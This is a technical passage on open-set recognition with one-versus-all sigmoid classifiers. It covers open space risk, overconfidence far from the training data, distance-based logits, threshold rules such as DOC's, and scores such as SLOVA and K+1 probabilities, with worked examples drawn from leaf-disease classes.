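With linear logits, an OVA classifier says yes to class k when w_k · f(x) + b_k > 0, which holds for all features on one side of a flat boundary, however far they are from any training example. Li, Xiao and Shen instead picture the region where the output is yes as a closed ball around the class's weight vector, which would exclude anything far away. A ball requires something extra, such as features of fixed length or a logit based on distance.

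In a test with the digits 0 to 5 as known classes and 6 to 9 as unknown, Jang and Kim found that a network with sigmoid outputs gave the unknown digits lower confidence than one with softmax. The sigmoid network had therefore learned, to some extent, to reject digits outside the negative examples it was trained on. In *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning*, however, they argue that training on known examples alone leaves any type of model too likely to accept unknown ones, and they add artificial unknown examples to the training.

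The premise that unknown inputs are unlike every known class depends on the world as well as the network. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studies inputs for which this premise fails. The relevant similarity is in the network's features, so a disease outside the five labels could look different from scab to a plant pathologist and still produce nearly the same features.

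### The same outputs in multi-label classification

Multi-label classification also uses K sigmoids and the same binary losses, but an input can have several correct labels. A photograph of a dog and a cat has a target of 1 for both classes. The gradient is q_k − t_k, so training pulls the sum of the outputs towards the number of labels in the image instead of towards one. In open-set recognition with OVA, each known input has exactly one label, so Shu and colleagues allow at most one class in the final answer, even when several outputs exceed their thresholds.

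When each class has its own output, several outputs can be high at once, and researchers interpret this differently. Jang and Kim take high probabilities for multiple classes as a sign that the input is unknown. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, take them as a sign that it is known, because an image with a recognisable dog and a recognisable cat provides two pieces of evidence. Their score, JointEnergy, sums log(1 + exp(z_k)) over all classes. It is 3.5 for the logits (3, −1, −2) and 6.1 for (3, 3, −6), so the second input is rated as more familiar. On MS-COCO, a set of photographs with 80 kinds of object, JointEnergy had an FPR95 of 33.5%, compared with 43.5% for the maximum logit. Summing the raw logits gave 95.5%, so their overall level was a poor signal even in a network trained with sigmoids.

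The meaning of two outputs near 1 depends on how the training images were labelled. With one label per image, an ambiguous leaf should not get two such outputs. If half the leaves that look like it have scab and half have rust, the outputs that minimise the OVA loss are 0.5 and 0.5. Two outputs of 0.95 therefore suggest something that the training data did not contain, which could be a leaf with both diseases. The original collection of apple leaves includes images with several labels, but Shah removed them because overlapping classes make it much harder to define what counts as unknown. A single-label OVA system that treats two yes answers as a sign of an unknown input would reject a leaf with both diseases, even though each disease is a known class.

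## When does a one-versus-all classifier stay overconfident?

A one-versus-all classifier rejects an input only if every output is low, but it is never trained to make them all low at once, because every training image belongs to a class whose output should be high. An unknown input can therefore get a confident positive output when it lies far from all the training data, where the outputs depend on how the logits happen to extrapolate, or when it lies close to a known class in a region with no negative training examples.

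### Half-spaces and open space risk

With a linear logit, each binary classifier accepts every input on one side of a flat boundary. Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine that separates dogs from frogs and birds. It labels a raccoon as a dog when the raccoon's features lie well beyond those of the dogs, because the training data has no negatives on that side. Far from the training data, the boundary's position is also close to arbitrary. One extra training example can tilt the boundary, and a tilt of 5 degrees shifts it by almost 9 units at a distance of 100 units.

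They measure the danger as open space risk. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier says yes and 0 elsewhere, let O be the open space, and let S be a large ball that contains O and the positive training examples. The risk is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

An open-set classifier should minimise this risk plus a weighted measure of its errors on the training data.

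Suppose the training data fit in a ball of radius r, and open space is the region between that ball and a larger one of radius R with the same centre. If the classifier accepts a half-space whose boundary passes through that centre, the risk in d dimensions is 1 − (r/R)^d. When R is twice r, the risk is 0.75 in two dimensions and about 0.999 in ten. It tends to one as R grows.

Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only inputs in the slab between them, so it rejects very high scores as well as low ones. The algorithm trains an ordinary linear SVM, puts the second plane at the highest-scoring positive example, and then moves both planes step by step to reduce the combined risk. If w is the width of the slab and w₊ is the width that just contains the positive examples, the main risk terms are w/w₊ + w₊/w. This sum is 2 when the slab fits exactly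 and 2.5 when it is twice or half as wide, so the planes move away from the exact fit only if that reduces training errors or if the user has set additional weights for the space near each plane.

Scheirer and colleagues give the slab an open space risk of zero because it fills a vanishing share of the ball as the ball grows. The formula above instead compares open space with the accepted region, so the slab's risk also tends to one, since most of the slab is far from the data. Dhifli and Diallo likewise point out that the slab has no limit in the directions parallel to its planes.

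Even so, adding the second plane helped. Scheirer and colleagues trained on photographs from Caltech 256 and took the unknowns from ImageNet. In one test, they trained each classifier on 70 positive images and 14 negatives from each of five other classes, then tested it on 87 negative classes. The slab had a statistically significant advantage in F1 score over other linear SVMs in all but one comparison. These classifiers used hand-designed image features, so the results do not show how much a second plane would help a modern network.

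### The ray argument with sigmoids

A ReLU network's logits become linear in the input far out along a ray. Hein and colleagues proved that under softmax, the lead of the logit with the largest slope then grows until its class has nearly all the probability. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that the logits in this outer region can be increasing or decreasing. Softmax confidence tends to one in both cases, but a sigmoid tends to one only if its logit is increasing.

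In the last region of the ray, logit k equals α(v_k · x) + a_k, where α is the factor that scales the input. As α grows, the sigmoid of this logit tends to one if the slope v_k · x is positive, tends to zero if the slope is negative, and stays at the sigmoid of a_k if the slope is zero. The highest of the K outputs therefore tends to one if any slope is positive, and to zero if all are negative.

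The table compares slopes of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 with the same slopes lowered by 0.5. All the constants a_k are zero.

| Scaling factor α | Top softmax probability, both cases | Top sigmoid, slopes 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 | Top sigmoid, slopes −0.2, −0.4, −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.99995 | above 0.99999 | 0.00005 |

A one-versus-all classifier can still be overconfident far from the training data, though this is no longer guaranteed as it is with softmax. The loss has no term for inputs in that region, so training does not directly control whether each class's score rises or falls as inputs move farther away.

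A linear output layer is also limited in how often it can reject. Suppose that every class weight vector has a negative dot product with some feature direction u, so that all K outputs tend to zero along u. In the opposite direction, −u, every dot product is positive and all K outputs tend to one. A network can avoid this only if its features never go in the direction −u. ReLU features have this property when u has no negative entries, because a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number.

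Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, use this property to build the all-negative case deliberately. They add a separate binary network that estimates whether an input is known, and constrain all its last-layer weights to be negative. Its ReLU features are never negative, so the logit falls as they grow. The combined system mixes the usual class probabilities with a uniform guess of 1/K, which gets more weight as the second network's output falls. Meinke et al. prove that confidence tends to 1/K along any ray on which these features keep changing, a condition that held in every case they checked.

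The constraint barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 95.01% for an ordinary network to 94.99%. But a guarantee about faraway inputs is little help with ordinary images. On its own, the yes-or-no network had an AUROC of only 0.629 for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, even though its training included outside photographs as negatives.

### Where a trained classifier says no

The signs of the slopes depend on the class weight vectors, and there is theory about how training arranges these. In neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, the features of each class shrink towards a single point and the K points spread out evenly. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, analyse an idealised model in which training can place the features anywhere on a sphere of radius one. The class vectors w_k also have length one, and the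 logit is

z_k = γ w_k · f(x) − b_k

where γ is a fixed scale. The offset b_k has the opposite sign to the one used so far. The loss is averaged within each class first, so large and small classes count equally.

They prove that cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy have the same arrangement at their minimum. Every image's features coincide with its class vector, any two class vectors have a product of −1/(K − 1), and all K offsets are equal. As in the earlier proof by Li, Xiao and Shen, only binary cross-entropy fixes the common offset b, here as the solution of a quadratic equation in exp(b). That equation can be rewritten, with σ for the sigmoid, as

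σ(γ − b) + (K − 1) · σ(−γ/(K − 1) − b) = 1

The first term is the output for the true class and the second is the total output for the other classes, so b is the offset at which a known image's outputs sum to one. For ten classes and γ = 8, b is 4.67, the output for the true class is 0.965, and the output for each other class is 0.004.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with binary cross-entropy. The offsets ended at 4.669, or at 4.664 when the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. These values are nearly equal, but all the images came from known classes.

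In this model, the classifier for a class accepts an input when the angle between the input's features and the class's vector is less than about 54 degrees. The features lie on a sphere and cannot grow without bound, so no output can exceed 0.965, however extreme the input.

Most networks do not fix the length of their features. Li, Xiao and Shen proved, under the idealised conditions described earlier, that the class vectors of such networks still have equal lengths, are spread evenly and sum to zero. If the features are r·u, where r is their length and u their direction, the logits are γ r (w_k · u) − b. Since the class vectors sum to zero, so do the K products w_k · u. Unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive, and the corresponding logit rises without limit as r grows.

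With the numbers above, and the class vectors scaled to length one, the features have to be this long before some class says yes:

- In the direction of a class vector, the product is 1, and that class says yes once r exceeds 0.58.
- Directly opposite a class vector, the other nine classes each have a product of 1/9, and all nine say yes once r exceeds 5.25.
- In a direction perpendicular to every class vector, all the outputs stay at 0.009, whatever the length.

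Except in the perpendicular directions, the classifier rejects inputs near the origin and accepts those far away, which is the reverse of what limiting open space risk requires. The exception could be important because ten vectors that sum to zero span only nine dimensions, while a standard ResNet-18 has 512 features. That leaves unknown inputs plenty of room to land where no class accepts them. Whether they do depends on the earlier layers, which the output layer cannot influence after training.

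The method can still work on ordinary photographs, because Pearce and colleagues found that unknown images have short feature vectors, which lie nearer the origin, where the classifier rejects every class. But if an unknown image has a long feature vector that points roughly towards a known class, the classifier confidently assigns the image to that class.

Adding an extra output for "unknown" does not fix this on its own. Li and colleagues analysed extra classes that have class vectors but no training images. As the binary loss approaches its minimum, the extra vectors coincide, become perpendicular to those of the known classes, and get an offset b that grows without limit. The extra outputs therefore tend to zero for every input, as expected for outputs that appear in the loss only as wrong answers. Li and colleagues mention that placeholder outputs have improved open-set recognition in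 earlier work, but those gains presumably came from some additional training signal.

### Logits based on distance

A more direct solution is to make the logit itself fall as the features move away from the class. Padhy and colleagues adopt a form that Macêdo and colleagues had proposed in 2019, z_k = −‖f(x) − w_k‖, in which w_k is no longer a direction but a learned class centre. The logit is zero at the centre and negative everywhere else, so an ordinary sigmoid could never exceed 0.5. They therefore double it. The equation in their paper has a sign slip that would make the output rise with distance, but the surrounding text makes the intended form clear:

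q_k = 2 / (1 + exp(d_k)), where d_k = ‖f(x) − w_k‖

The output is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and 0.095 at distance 3. It falls to 0.5 at a distance of log 3, or about 1.1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier accepts only inputs within that distance of a centre, and the accepted region is now bounded in every direction.

Distance-based outputs also change the ray argument. Far enough along a ray, the features of a ReLU network either stay constant or move in a straight line at constant speed. If they move, their distance from every centre grows without limit and all K outputs tend to zero, which linear logits could not guarantee. This guarantee depends on distance in feature space, so it does not protect against an unknown image whose features land inside one of the balls.

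Distances followed by softmax lose most of the benefit, because softmax uses only the differences between logits. By the triangle inequality, the distances from an input to two centres can never differ by more than the distance between the centres. As the input moves away, this difference settles at a value that depends only on the direction of travel. For example, suppose the scab centre is at position 0 on a line and the rust centre at position 4:

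| Position of the input | Distance to scab, rust | Softmax probability of scab | OVA output for scab | OVA output for rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 0.500 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| −3 | 3, 7 | 0.982 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| −100 | 100, 104 | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Softmax confidence no longer approaches one, but an input 100 units from the centre of the scab class gets a confidence of 0.982, the same as an input exactly at the centre.

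Softmax loss also does less to bring each centre close to its own class's images. The loss is small once each image is sufficiently closer to its own centre than to the others, even if it is far from all of them. Padhy and colleagues describe the learned point as a pivot point rather than a centre. With the one-versus-all loss, the output for an image's own class reaches 1 only when the image's features are at distance zero from that class's centre, so training pulls the two together.

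They demonstrate both effects on a toy problem with ten classes of 1,000 points each, scattered around centres on a circle in the plane. The network had two hidden layers of 16 units and classified every training point correctly with each loss. With distances and softmax, confidence was uniform within infinite regions separated by the class boundaries. With distances and OVA outputs, confidence was high around the training points and fell off in every direction. The learned centres also lay close to the middle of their classes with OVA, but not with softmax. The toy problem confirms the geometric argument, but it gave the network little opportunity to map unknown inputs onto known ones.

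Distance-based outputs also have drawbacks. An input halfway between scab and rust scores 0.238 for both, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects it even though it may well belong to one of them. In Padhy and colleagues' image tests, this overlap in scores between ambiguous known images and unknown ones lowered AUROC. The researchers also had trouble matching softmax accuracy with distance-based outputs on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, possibly because each training batch contains only a few images per class and gives a poor estimate of where the centres should move.

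Dhifli and Diallo's method, Galaxy-X, encloses each class in a ball. The centre is the average of the class's training examples, rather than a point learned by gradient descent, and the radius is the distance to the farthest example. An input outside every ball is labelled unknown. If several balls contain the input, an ordinary classifier trained on just those classes assigns the label. The radius adapts to each class, but a single unusual or mislabelled example can inflate it, so the method includes a parameter for shrinking or enlarging the balls.

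### Unknown classes that resemble a known one

A bounded region does not prevent overconfidence when an unknown input lies inside it. A new leaf disease could fall inside the scab region if it differs from scab only in details that don't help distinguish the five known classes, because training did not require the network to represent those details. Scheirer and colleagues call the general problem negative set bias.

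Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022), in *UQGAN*, respond by generating the missing negatives. They surround each class separately with artificial images that are close to it but do not belong to it, using a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce examples that a second network, the critic, cannot tell from real ones. The procedure has four parts:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress each training image into a short code and to reconstruct the image from the code and its class label. Its weights then stay fixed.
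2. The generator receives random noise and a class label, say scab, and produces a code. Its loss is lower when the critic takes the code for that of a real scab image, and also when the OVA classifier says that the decoded image is not scab. These two goals pull against each other, so the codes should end up near the edge of the class.
3. When the codes are short, a further term spreads them out in different directions around the real ones, so that they enclose the class instead of gathering on one side.
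4. The classifier trains on the decoded images as extra negatives, in alternation with the generator.

An image generated for scab is a negative only for the scab output. If it looks like rust, it does no harm, because the loss does not train the rust output to reject it.

Oberdiek and colleagues trained on half the classes in each of four datasets. They used the other half, pooled with images from several other datasets, as the unknowns. The table gives their results without dropout, a technique that switches off random units in the network.

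| Known classes | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, plain OVA | AUROC, OVA with generated negatives | ECE, plain OVA | ECE, OVA with generated negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from MNIST | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 5 from CIFAR-10 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.086 | 0.104 |
| 50 from CIFAR-100 | 0.677 | 0.630 | 0.801 | 0.239 | 0.343 |
| 100 from Tiny ImageNet | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.793 | 0.116 | 0.489 |

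Plain OVA was no better than softmax on the two datasets with few classes and clearly worse on the two with many. On Tiny ImageNet it was barely better than chance. The missing negatives seem to be a large part of the reason, since the same kind of classifier reached 0.958 there when its training included images from the datasets that served as unknowns. No deployed system would have those images, but the result shows that separate sigmoid outputs can reject unknowns when trained on similar images.

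Generated negatives closed much of the gap on three of the four datasets. On MNIST, where there was little room for improvement, the method did particularly well on the remaining digits, the unknowns most similar to the known classes. Accuracy on known classes rose from 82.8% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 but fell slightly on Tiny ImageNet.

The last two columns show that the generated images more than quadrupled the basic method's calibration error on Tiny ImageNet. Averaging over several predictions with dropout brought the error down to 0.059 and raised AUROC to 0.950. The abstract's claim that the generated images do not significantly affect calibration therefore fits the version with dropout much better than the basic method.

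Generated negatives are also limited to what the generator can produce. The autoencoder was trained only on known classes, so its decoded images are variations on those, and a new disease might differ from scab in a way that none of them reproduces. These negatives also lie close around each known class, so a network with linear logits can still assign a high class probability to inputs far beyond them.

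## How do K yes-or-no answers become one class or a rejection?

DOC, the text classifier that Shu and colleagues built in 2017, uses the simplest rule. It rejects an input if every class's output q_k is below that class's threshold t_k, and otherwise returns the class with the highest output. With all thresholds at 0.5, it rejects the earlier image with logits (−2, −6, −7) and labels the one with logits (3, −1, −2) as scab.

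When the thresholds differ, the rule can return a class whose output is below its own threshold. Suppose scab has an output of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.85, while rust has an output of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.60. The system does not reject the image, because rust passes, but it returns scab, because scab has the higher output. Choosing only among the classes that pass would avoid this. The problem should rarely matter, because training with one label per image discourages two high outputs.

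### How DOC sets its thresholds

Shu and colleagues want thresholds above 0.5, closer to the training examples of each class. They take four steps for each class k:

1. Collect the outputs q_k for all training documents of that class. Most are slightly below 1.
2. Treat these outputs as the lower half of a bell curve centred on 1, and add the missing upper half by reflection, so that an output of 0.97 gets a partner at 1.03.
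3. Compute the standard deviation s_k of the enlarged set.
4. Set t_k = max(0.5, 1 − 3s_k).

The reflection makes the mean 1, so the spread s_k is the root mean square of the gaps between the outputs and 1. For example, outputs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.92 give a spread of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.85. Once the spread exceeds 1/6, the threshold stays at 0.5.

Three standard deviations is a common cut-off for outliers. If the outputs followed half a bell curve, only about 0.3% of a class's own examples would fall below it. Even if they don't, at most one in nine training examples can lie 3s_k or more below 1, because a larger share would push the mean squared gap above s_k².

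Squared gaps also make the threshold sensitive to bad labels. If 99 documents have an output of 0.95 and one mislabelled document has 0.05, the threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.68. Overfitting instead makes the threshold too strict, because outputs on the training documents are then closer to 1 than outputs on new ones.

### DOC's results on text

Shu and colleagues tested DOC on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 forum posts on 20 topics, and on Amazon reviews of 50 kinds of product, with 1,000 reviews of each. They trained on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes, tested on all the classes, and averaged the results over ten random choices of training classes.

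They compared DOC with two earlier methods, OpenMax and cbsSVM. OpenMax starts from a softmax network and uses the distance between an input's activations and each class's average to estimate the probability that the input is unknown. cbsSVM is one-versus-rest, like DOC, and trains one SVM per class on measures of similarity to the class centres. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

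| Method | Newsgroups, 25% known | 50% | 75% | Reviews, 25% known | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 35.7 | 59.9 | 76.2 | 41.6 | 57.0 | 64.2 |
| cbsSVM | 59.3 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 55.7 | 61.5 | 58.6 |
| DOC, all thresholds 0.5 | 75.9 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| DOC, fitted thresholds | 82.3 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 61.2 | 64.8 | 66.6 |

The fitted thresholds helped most when only a quarter of the classes were known, so that about three quarters of the test documents were unknown. On the reviews, they raised macro-F1 by 10 points, and without them DOC was worse than cbsSVM. With 75% of the newsgroups known, the fitted thresholds lowered macro-F1 slightly. A stricter threshold rejects more unknown documents but also more known ones, so the best value depends on how common unknown documents are, which cannot be determined from the training data.

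These results do not show that sigmoids caused DOC's lead over OpenMax, because Shu and colleagues did not test a softmax classifier with a simple threshold on its highest probability. They compared plain softmax with sigmoids only when all classes were known, and the two scored nearly the same (91.9 and 92.6 on the newsgroups, 69.2 and 69.8 on the reviews). They also ran OpenMax with its default settings, although they note that it needs examples of unknown classes for tuning. In a later comparison on images by Jang and Kim, DOC did better than softmax.

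### Other ways to set the thresholds

In the same 2021 work, Jang and Kim set each class's threshold so that 95% of its training examples pass. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and a single mislabelled example hardly moves the threshold. It fixes the share of known training inputs that the system rejects, but not the share of unknown inputs that it accepts.

Extreme-value calibration concentrates on the most difficult training examples. The boundary of the scab class has to lie somewhere between the lowest scab outputs for scab leaves and the highest scab outputs for other leaves, so the examples in the middle of either group provide little information about it. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to each of these two tails. One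 fit gives the probability that an output is high enough to come from the class, and the other the probability that it is too high to come from the rest:

P₊ = 1 − exp(−((q_k − ν₊)/λ₊)^κ₊)

P₋ = exp(−((−q_k − ν₋)/λ₋)^κ₋)

Here ν, λ and κ are the location, scale and shape of each fitted curve. The system picks the class with the largest product P₊ × P₋, or rejects the input if that product is below a threshold θ.

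Both factors rise with q_k, so for each class the product reaches θ exactly when q_k reaches a particular value. Extreme-value calibration is therefore another way to choose t_k when deciding whether to accept a given class, though it can also change which class ranks first. Jang and Kim choose θ and the tail size by temporarily treating some known classes as unknown. This lets them test how well the system rejects new classes, but the settings that work best for those classes may not suit others.

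On handwritten characters and on CIFAR-100, their method clearly outperformed DOC when there were many unknown classes. On photographs of faces, DOC was slightly better once unknown classes outnumbered known ones by about three to one. Some of the known people had fewer than 100 photographs, so the small fraction of outputs used to fit the curves contained too few examples to fit them well. Their network also had extra layers for each class, so not all of the gains can be attributed to calibration.

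### An extra class for unknown inputs

Cheng and colleagues convert the K outputs into K + 1 probabilities that sum to one, with the additional one for "unknown". Their proof uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from several sources. One can reach the same formula by treating the K answers as independent and listing the possible patterns:

- The probability of a yes for class k and a no for every other class is q_k · Π(1 − q_j), where the product runs over all j other than k.
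- The probability of a no for every class is Π(1 − q_j), where the product runs over all K classes.
- The remaining patterns contain two or more yeses. They are impossible if an input has at most one label, so they can be dropped and the other K + 1 probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

The odds of a yes, q_k / (1 − q_k), are equal to exp(z_k). Dividing everything by the probability of a no for every class therefore leaves a weight of exp(z_k) for class k and a weight of 1 for "unknown":

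p_k = exp(z_k) / (1 + Σ exp(z_j))

p_unknown = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(z_j))

Since exp(0) = 1, this is softmax over K + 1 classes, with the logit of the extra class fixed at zero. Adding a constant to the K real logits now changes the probabilities, because the extra logit stays at zero. Ordinary softmax gives the same probabilities for the images with logits (−2, −6, −7) and (3, −1, −2). With the extra class, the first image is unknown with probability 0.88 and scab with probability 0.12, while the second is unknown with probability 0.05 and scab with probability 0.93.

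p_unknown ranks inputs in the same order as the existing energy score, E = −log Σ exp(z_j), because p_unknown = 1 / (1 + exp(−E)), the sigmoid of E. The two scores therefore have the same AUROC and FPR95 on the same network.

Choosing the most probable of the K + 1 classes gives the same decisions, apart from ties, as the plain rule with every threshold at 0.5, because "unknown" has the largest probability only if no exp(z_k) is above 1, which means that no sigmoid output is above 0.5. The two approaches also ranked inputs about equally well in a test on a single network trained on CIFAR-100, where Cheng and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.805 with a score built from the K + 1 probabilities and 0.799 with the highest sigmoid output.

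p_unknown also can't be read as the actual probability that an input is unknown, because the formula treats the answers as independent. If a leaf must have either scab or rust, a yes for one means a no for the other. When the leaf's outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the formula gives "unknown" a probability of one third, even though similar leaves in training always had one of the two diseases.

Ambiguity alone cannot push p_unknown above 0.5. If the outputs sum to one, as they should for a known input, the odds sum to more than one, which keeps p_unknown below 0.5. But Cheng and colleagues label an input unknown whenever p_unknown is the largest of the K + 1 probabilities. A leaf with outputs of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets 0.39 for "unknown" and only 0.26 for scab, so the system reports a new class when the leaf is merely hard to classify.

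Cheng and colleagues suggest that training the K + 1 probabilities directly with cross-entropy could, to some extent, have a similar effect to the OVA loss, though their own method uses this (K + 1)-class loss only alongside the OVA loss. The similarity is doubtful when all the training images come from known classes. The gradient for logit k is again p_k − t_k, but the K gradients now sum to −p_unknown, so a step applied directly to the logits always raises their sum. The OVA loss lowers the sum whenever the outputs add up to more than one.

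### When two classes both say yes

An image with logits (3, 3, −6) has an output of 0.953 for both scab and rust. The plain rule accepts it and picks whichever output is higher, so a tiny difference decides the label.

Cheng and colleagues allow a third outcome. If a known class has the largest of the K + 1 probabilities but does not exceed a second threshold, δ, the system rejects the input as ambiguous instead of unknown. This image gets 0.49 for scab, 0.49 for rust and 0.02 for "unknown", so with δ at 0.6 the system would reject it as ambiguous. Someone reviewing the rejected images could then photograph the leaf again instead of looking for a new disease.

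Wójcik, Grela and colleagues (2022), in *SLOVA*, also want a double yes to lower the confidence, since only one label can be correct. SLOVA stands for "single label one-vs-all". Its score for class k is the probability of a yes for that class and a no for all the others:

P_k = q_k · Π(1 − q_j), with the product over every class j other than k.

The confidence is the largest P_k, which is high only if one output is near 1 and the others are near 0. For the leaf with two yeses, it is 0.953 × 0.047 × 0.998, or 0.045. P_k is the product from the derivation of the K + 1 probabilities, but without the rescaling, so the probability of two or more yeses lowers every P_k. The predicted label is still the class with the highest logit, because the ratio of P_k to P_j is exp(z_k − z_j).

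The product also lowers the confidence of clear cases. For the logits (3, −1, −2) it is only 0.61, because the outputs of 0.27 for rust and 0.12 for powdery mildew both reduce it. The effect can grow with the number of classes: with 1,000 classes, an output of just 0.001 for each wrong class limits the confidence to 0.37. Wójcik and colleagues correct for this after training by applying a function c to the product:

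c(P) = β_1 P^α_1 + … + β_M P^α_M

The exponents are positive and the weights β sum to one. The function is fitted to validation data plus images of random noise, which count as wrong for every class. It always rises with P, so it changes the confidence without changing the ranking. On CIFAR-10 images with and without distortions, the product had lower calibration error than the highest sigmoid output, and the correction reduced the error further.

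Using SLOVA's confidence to detect unknown inputs brings back a weakness of softmax, because confidence can be low either when no class accepts an image or when several do. The image with logits (−2, −6, −7), which no class accepts, has a confidence of 0.12, while the leaf that resembles both scab and rust has 0.045 and so looks less familiar. Wójcik and colleagues also define the probability of "none" as the product of all K values 1 − q_k. This separates the two images, since it is 0.88 for the first and 0.002 for the leaf. Its negative logarithm equals JointEnergy, a score from multi-label classification in which several high outputs add to the evidence that an image is known.

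Wójcik and colleagues apply the ray argument to SLOVA in a proof about inputs far from the training data. Far along almost any ray, each sigmoid output of a ReLU network tends to zero or one. They in effect assume that both limits are equally likely and that the outputs are independent. The highest output then tends to one unless all K outputs tend to zero, which has probability 1/2^K. SLOVA's confidence tends to one only if exactly one output does. They give this probability as 1/2^K too, but this can happen in K ways, so it should be K/2^K. With ten classes, the corrected probability is about 1% instead of 0.1%, still far below the 99.9% for the highest output.

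The coin-flip assumption is a bigger problem than the counting error. If the class weight vectors are evenly spread and the features grow in the direction of one of them, that class's classifier outputs yes and all the others output no, so SLOVA becomes as confident as plain OVA. The argument still holds in directions where several classifiers output yes. Wójcik and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 test images in random directions and found that plain OVA's average confidence approached one, while SLOVA's fell to a small value.

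They also measured average confidence on ordinary unknown images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.764 with softmax to 0.640 with SLOVA on CIFAR-100 images, and from 0.800 to 0.644 on house numbers. Across three training sets and four sets of unknowns for each, SLOVA had the lowest confidence of five methods in 9 of 12 cases. This is weak evidence of better detection, because the product also lowers confidence on known images, and the comparison does not show how well the scores separated known from unknown images. It also omits plain OVA, so the effect of the product can't be separated from that of the sigmoids.

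### Comparing each logit with the others

Jang and Kim use the other classes' answers differently. A scab leaf should have a high logit for scab and low logits for everything else, but the sigmoids hide most of the second part, because an output is close to zero whether its logit is −6 or −12. They therefore work with the logits and define a collective decision score for each class:

cds_k = z_k − (average logit of the other K − 1 classes)

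The system rejects the input unless the score is above the class's threshold, which is set so that 95% of the class's training examples pass.

Adding the same constant to every logit raises both terms equally, so the score does not change. The score therefore discards the overall level of the logits, which separate sigmoids make available and softmax removes. The scab score is −2 + 6.5 = 4.5 for logits (−2, −6, −7) and 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 for (3, −1, −2). The image with two yeses also scores 4.5.

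| | (−2, −6, −7) | (3, −1, −2) | (3, 3, −6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sigmoid output | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "unknown", K + 1 classes | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| SLOVA confidence | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.045 |
| Highest collective decision score | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If scab and rust had the same threshold, the collective decision score would accept all three images or reject all three. But the K + 1 probabilities identify the first as unknown, the second as scab and the third as known but unclear.

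This loss may matter little in some networks. The score equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between z_k and the average of all K logits. If that average is the same for every input, as it is after idealised OVA training with one linear output layer, the highest collective decision score ranks inputs exactly as the maximum logit does. The loss matters when the average logit is lower for unknown inputs than for known ones. Jang and Kim found that the method improved open-set recognition, but they changed the score and the thresholds together, so part of the gain may come from better thresholds.

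### Training for a chosen cost of rejection

The loss from a rejection can also be known. Suppose it is c, with c below 0.5, and the loss from a wrong label is 1. By Chow's rule, the best policy is then to reject when no class has a probability above 1 − c. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that this does not require knowing the exact probabilities. If c = 0.2, for example, K binary classifiers only need to determine whether each probability exceeds 0.8.

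They build the threshold into the training by giving the two kinds of mistake different weights. A wrong yes costs 1 − c and a wrong no costs c. If the probability of scab is p, answering yes has an expected cost of 0.8(1 − p) and answering no has one of 0.2p, so yes is cheaper only when p is above 0.8. With g_k as the score for class k and φ as an ordinary loss for binary classifiers, the loss for an example of class y is

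L = c · φ(g_y) + (1 − c) · Σ φ(−g_k), with the sum over every class k other than y.

The system rejects an input if no score is positive or if more than one is. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that, for any φ that leads to the best binary decisions, minimising this loss exactly gives Chow's rule. That includes losses whose scores cannot be turned into probabilities, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines.

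They take an all-no answer as a sign that the input is far from every class and a double yes as a sign of ambiguity, but acknowledge that an ambiguous input can also get an all-no answer. With perfect classifiers and c = 0.2, for example, a leaf with a 60% chance of scab and a 40% chance of rust gets two noes, because neither probability is above 0.8. It could never get two yeses, because two probabilities above one half would sum to more than one. A double yes from such a system therefore always means that at least one classifier's probability is wrong.

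Double yeses were rare, and ignoring them when deciding what to reject had little effect on the results. Handwritten digits that got two yeses often looked like two different digits, such as 4 and 9, while those that got none looked more irregular.

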